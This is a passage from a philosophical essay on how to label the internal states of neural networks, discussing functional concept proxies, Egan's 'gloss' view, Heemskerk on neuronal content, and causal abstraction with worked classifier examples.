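One option is to specify the tasks for which a label holds. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, argues that networks have stand-ins for concepts rather than concepts themselves. A part of a network is a *functional concept proxy* for a set of tasks if it plays the causal role a concept would play in every task in the set, but fails to do so in at least one task outside it.

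Boge's examples include a network that generates pictures. Researchers found units that were active where the network drew trees, and the trees disappeared as the researchers set more of those units to zero. For this task, the units did what the concept of a tree would do. The researchers also found units that put meaningless smudges into pictures. Boge thinks a system that connects beds with smudges has probably learned which pixels occur together rather than what a bed is. He takes a similar view of the altered panda, suggesting that "panda" and "gibbon" are, for the network, only patterns of pixels that usually occur with the animals.

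On this view, a dog unit is a proxy for the concept of a dog on photographs like those it was trained on. People can keep a short, useful label and know where to stop relying on it. The view also allows that a network might do better than people by having a proxy for a real pattern that no person has a concept of. The fragile patterns in photographs may turn out to be patterns of this kind.

The drawback is that people can't use the label to make predictions outside its range, where they most need them. The range is also hard to state. "Pictures that look like the training pictures" would include the altered cat, so the range has to be something like "photographs from this source that nobody has altered", which is a broad description. Read strictly, the definition requires the proxy to work in every case within the range. Even the best classifiers make some mistakes on ordinary photographs,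 so in practice people would also have to state an error rate.

### Labels as a gloss on the mathematics

In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan keeps the labels but leaves them out of the theory. The theory consists of the mathematical function, the steps that compute it, the physical parts that carry out those steps, and facts about the normal environment, such as which properties of the scene regularly occur with which inner states. Egan calls a statement about what a state represents a "gloss", an informal description that suits the explainer's purpose. For the frog, a theorist might choose "fly" to explain its place in its habitat, "food" to explain how it survives, and "small dark moving thing" to explain how it catches prey.

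Applied to a classifier, the theory would include the dog unit's function and the fact that its value goes up when dogs are present in the training source. The word "dog" would be a gloss, and the response to an altered image of a cat is a mistake only under this gloss. That would explain why no measurement could settle which of the philosophical theories was right about the cat.

People can then have both exact predictions and ordinary labels, but they have to give up the idea that a unit can be in error regardless of anyone's purposes. A reader of the blog also objected that Egan can't separate the theory from the gloss so neatly, because a scientist must already interpret the mechanism as catching prey to decide which facts about the environment belong in the theory. Egan agreed that scientists start from something they describe in such terms, but said it doesn't follow that their explanation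 has to use them.

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, argues that scientists sometimes classify cells by what they represent. He discusses a study of monkeys in which Chang and Tsao described every face with 50 numbers, half for its shape, such as the position of the hairline, and half for its appearance apart from shape, such as the texture of the skin. Each brain cell they studied seemed to multiply the 50 numbers by its own weights and add the results. Chang and Tsao nevertheless distinguished cells that respond mainly to shape from cells that respond mainly to appearance. Both kinds do the same sort of calculation, so Heemskerk concludes that the researchers distinguished them by content.

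The obvious reply is that the cells have different weights and so compute different functions. Heemskerk considers this and answers that the weights are arbitrary numbers until someone says which aspect of a face each one goes with. His answer seems too weak as an objection to classifying by intrinsic function, because two cells with different weights give different values for some faces, which is enough to tell them apart. But it does support the point about explanation, since learning that a cell's first 25 weights are large explains nothing about how monkeys recognise faces unless one also knows that those weights apply to shape.

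Heemskerk usefully restricts what a cell represents to the information that the rest of the brain can extract from it, which may be less than researchers can extract with their instruments. Some of the networks that Kirichenko and colleagues trained gave answers that seemed not to depend on the clothes in a picture, although a new last layer could tell coats from dresses. Under this restriction, the earlier layers probably didn't represent the clothes for the original network, because no later part of it used that information.

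### Between pixels and dogs

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe networks by simple diagrams of causes and effects that match what happens inside. A diagram is a *causal abstraction* of a network if there is a way to translate the network's states into the diagram's states, and changes to the network into changes to the diagram, so that

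translation of (the network's result after a change) = the diagram's result after the translated change.

The main example is a puzzle with two pairs of objects. The task is to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A natural diagram has three steps: check whether the first pair matches, check whether the second pair matches, and compare the two results.

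Geiger and colleagues also describe a small hand-built network that represents each object by a number. For the first pair, one neuron subtracts the second number from the first, another subtracts the first from the second, and both replace negative results with zero. Both neurons are therefore at zero if the objects match, and one is above zero if they don't. "The first pair matches" in the diagram translates into "these two neurons have equal values" in the network. To test the translation, researchers can run the network on a matching pair, overwrite the two neurons with their values for a pair that doesn't match, and check whether the final answer changes as it would in the diagram. In a network that had learned the puzzle, Geiger and colleagues found no single group of neurons for each step, but the steps did correspond to directions in a layer's activations.

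The same kind of test would work for the cow and camel classifier, whose score was 2.94 × background + 2.44 × shape. For a cow on grass, the score is 2.94 + 2.44 = 5.38. If researchers overwrote the background direction with its value for a picture of sand, the score should fall to −2.94 + 2.44 = −0.50, and the answer should change to "camel". If the answer didn't change, the description would be wrong about how the network works, even if it gave the right answer for every ordinary photograph.

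A diagram like this is much shorter than the full function, and people can understand it. It can also show where a failure begins. When Sabour and colleagues altered a photograph of a car to copy the hidden activations produced by a picture of a dog, the later layers treated those activations much as they would if the photograph showed a dog. A diagram of the later steps could therefore still be correct, and the mistake would be in the step from the pixels to the hidden layer.

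The result is partly narrow, because every duplicate of the network has the same causal structure. It is also partly broad, because Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have meanings, and the steps in between get their meanings partly from these. In the twin classifier trained on animals that only look like dogs, the same step might need a different name.

People also have to choose which translations to allow. Sutter and colleagues proved that, if any translation is allowed, a network that solves a task implements *every* method of solving it, provided the network is large enough and loses almost no information from one layer to the next. Geiger and colleagues accept this as a minimal sense of "implements", but argue that a diagram will help to predict answers to new inputs only if its steps correspond to states that the network itself uses. This is one reason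 why researchers often allow only simple translations, such as directions. Even then, a direction that researchers find using ordinary photographs may not play the same part when the pictures are unusual.

The choice of diagram also affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose that a network follows the three steps except that it treats one pair of different objects as matching. People would naturally say that the network misrepresents this pair, but a second diagram that includes the exception fits the network exactly, and under that diagram the response is correct. To call the response a mistake, people have to prefer the simpler, slightly less accurate diagram. This is the disjunction problem again. The intrinsic function includes every exception, so someone who described a dog unit by its function alone could never say that it had made a mistake.
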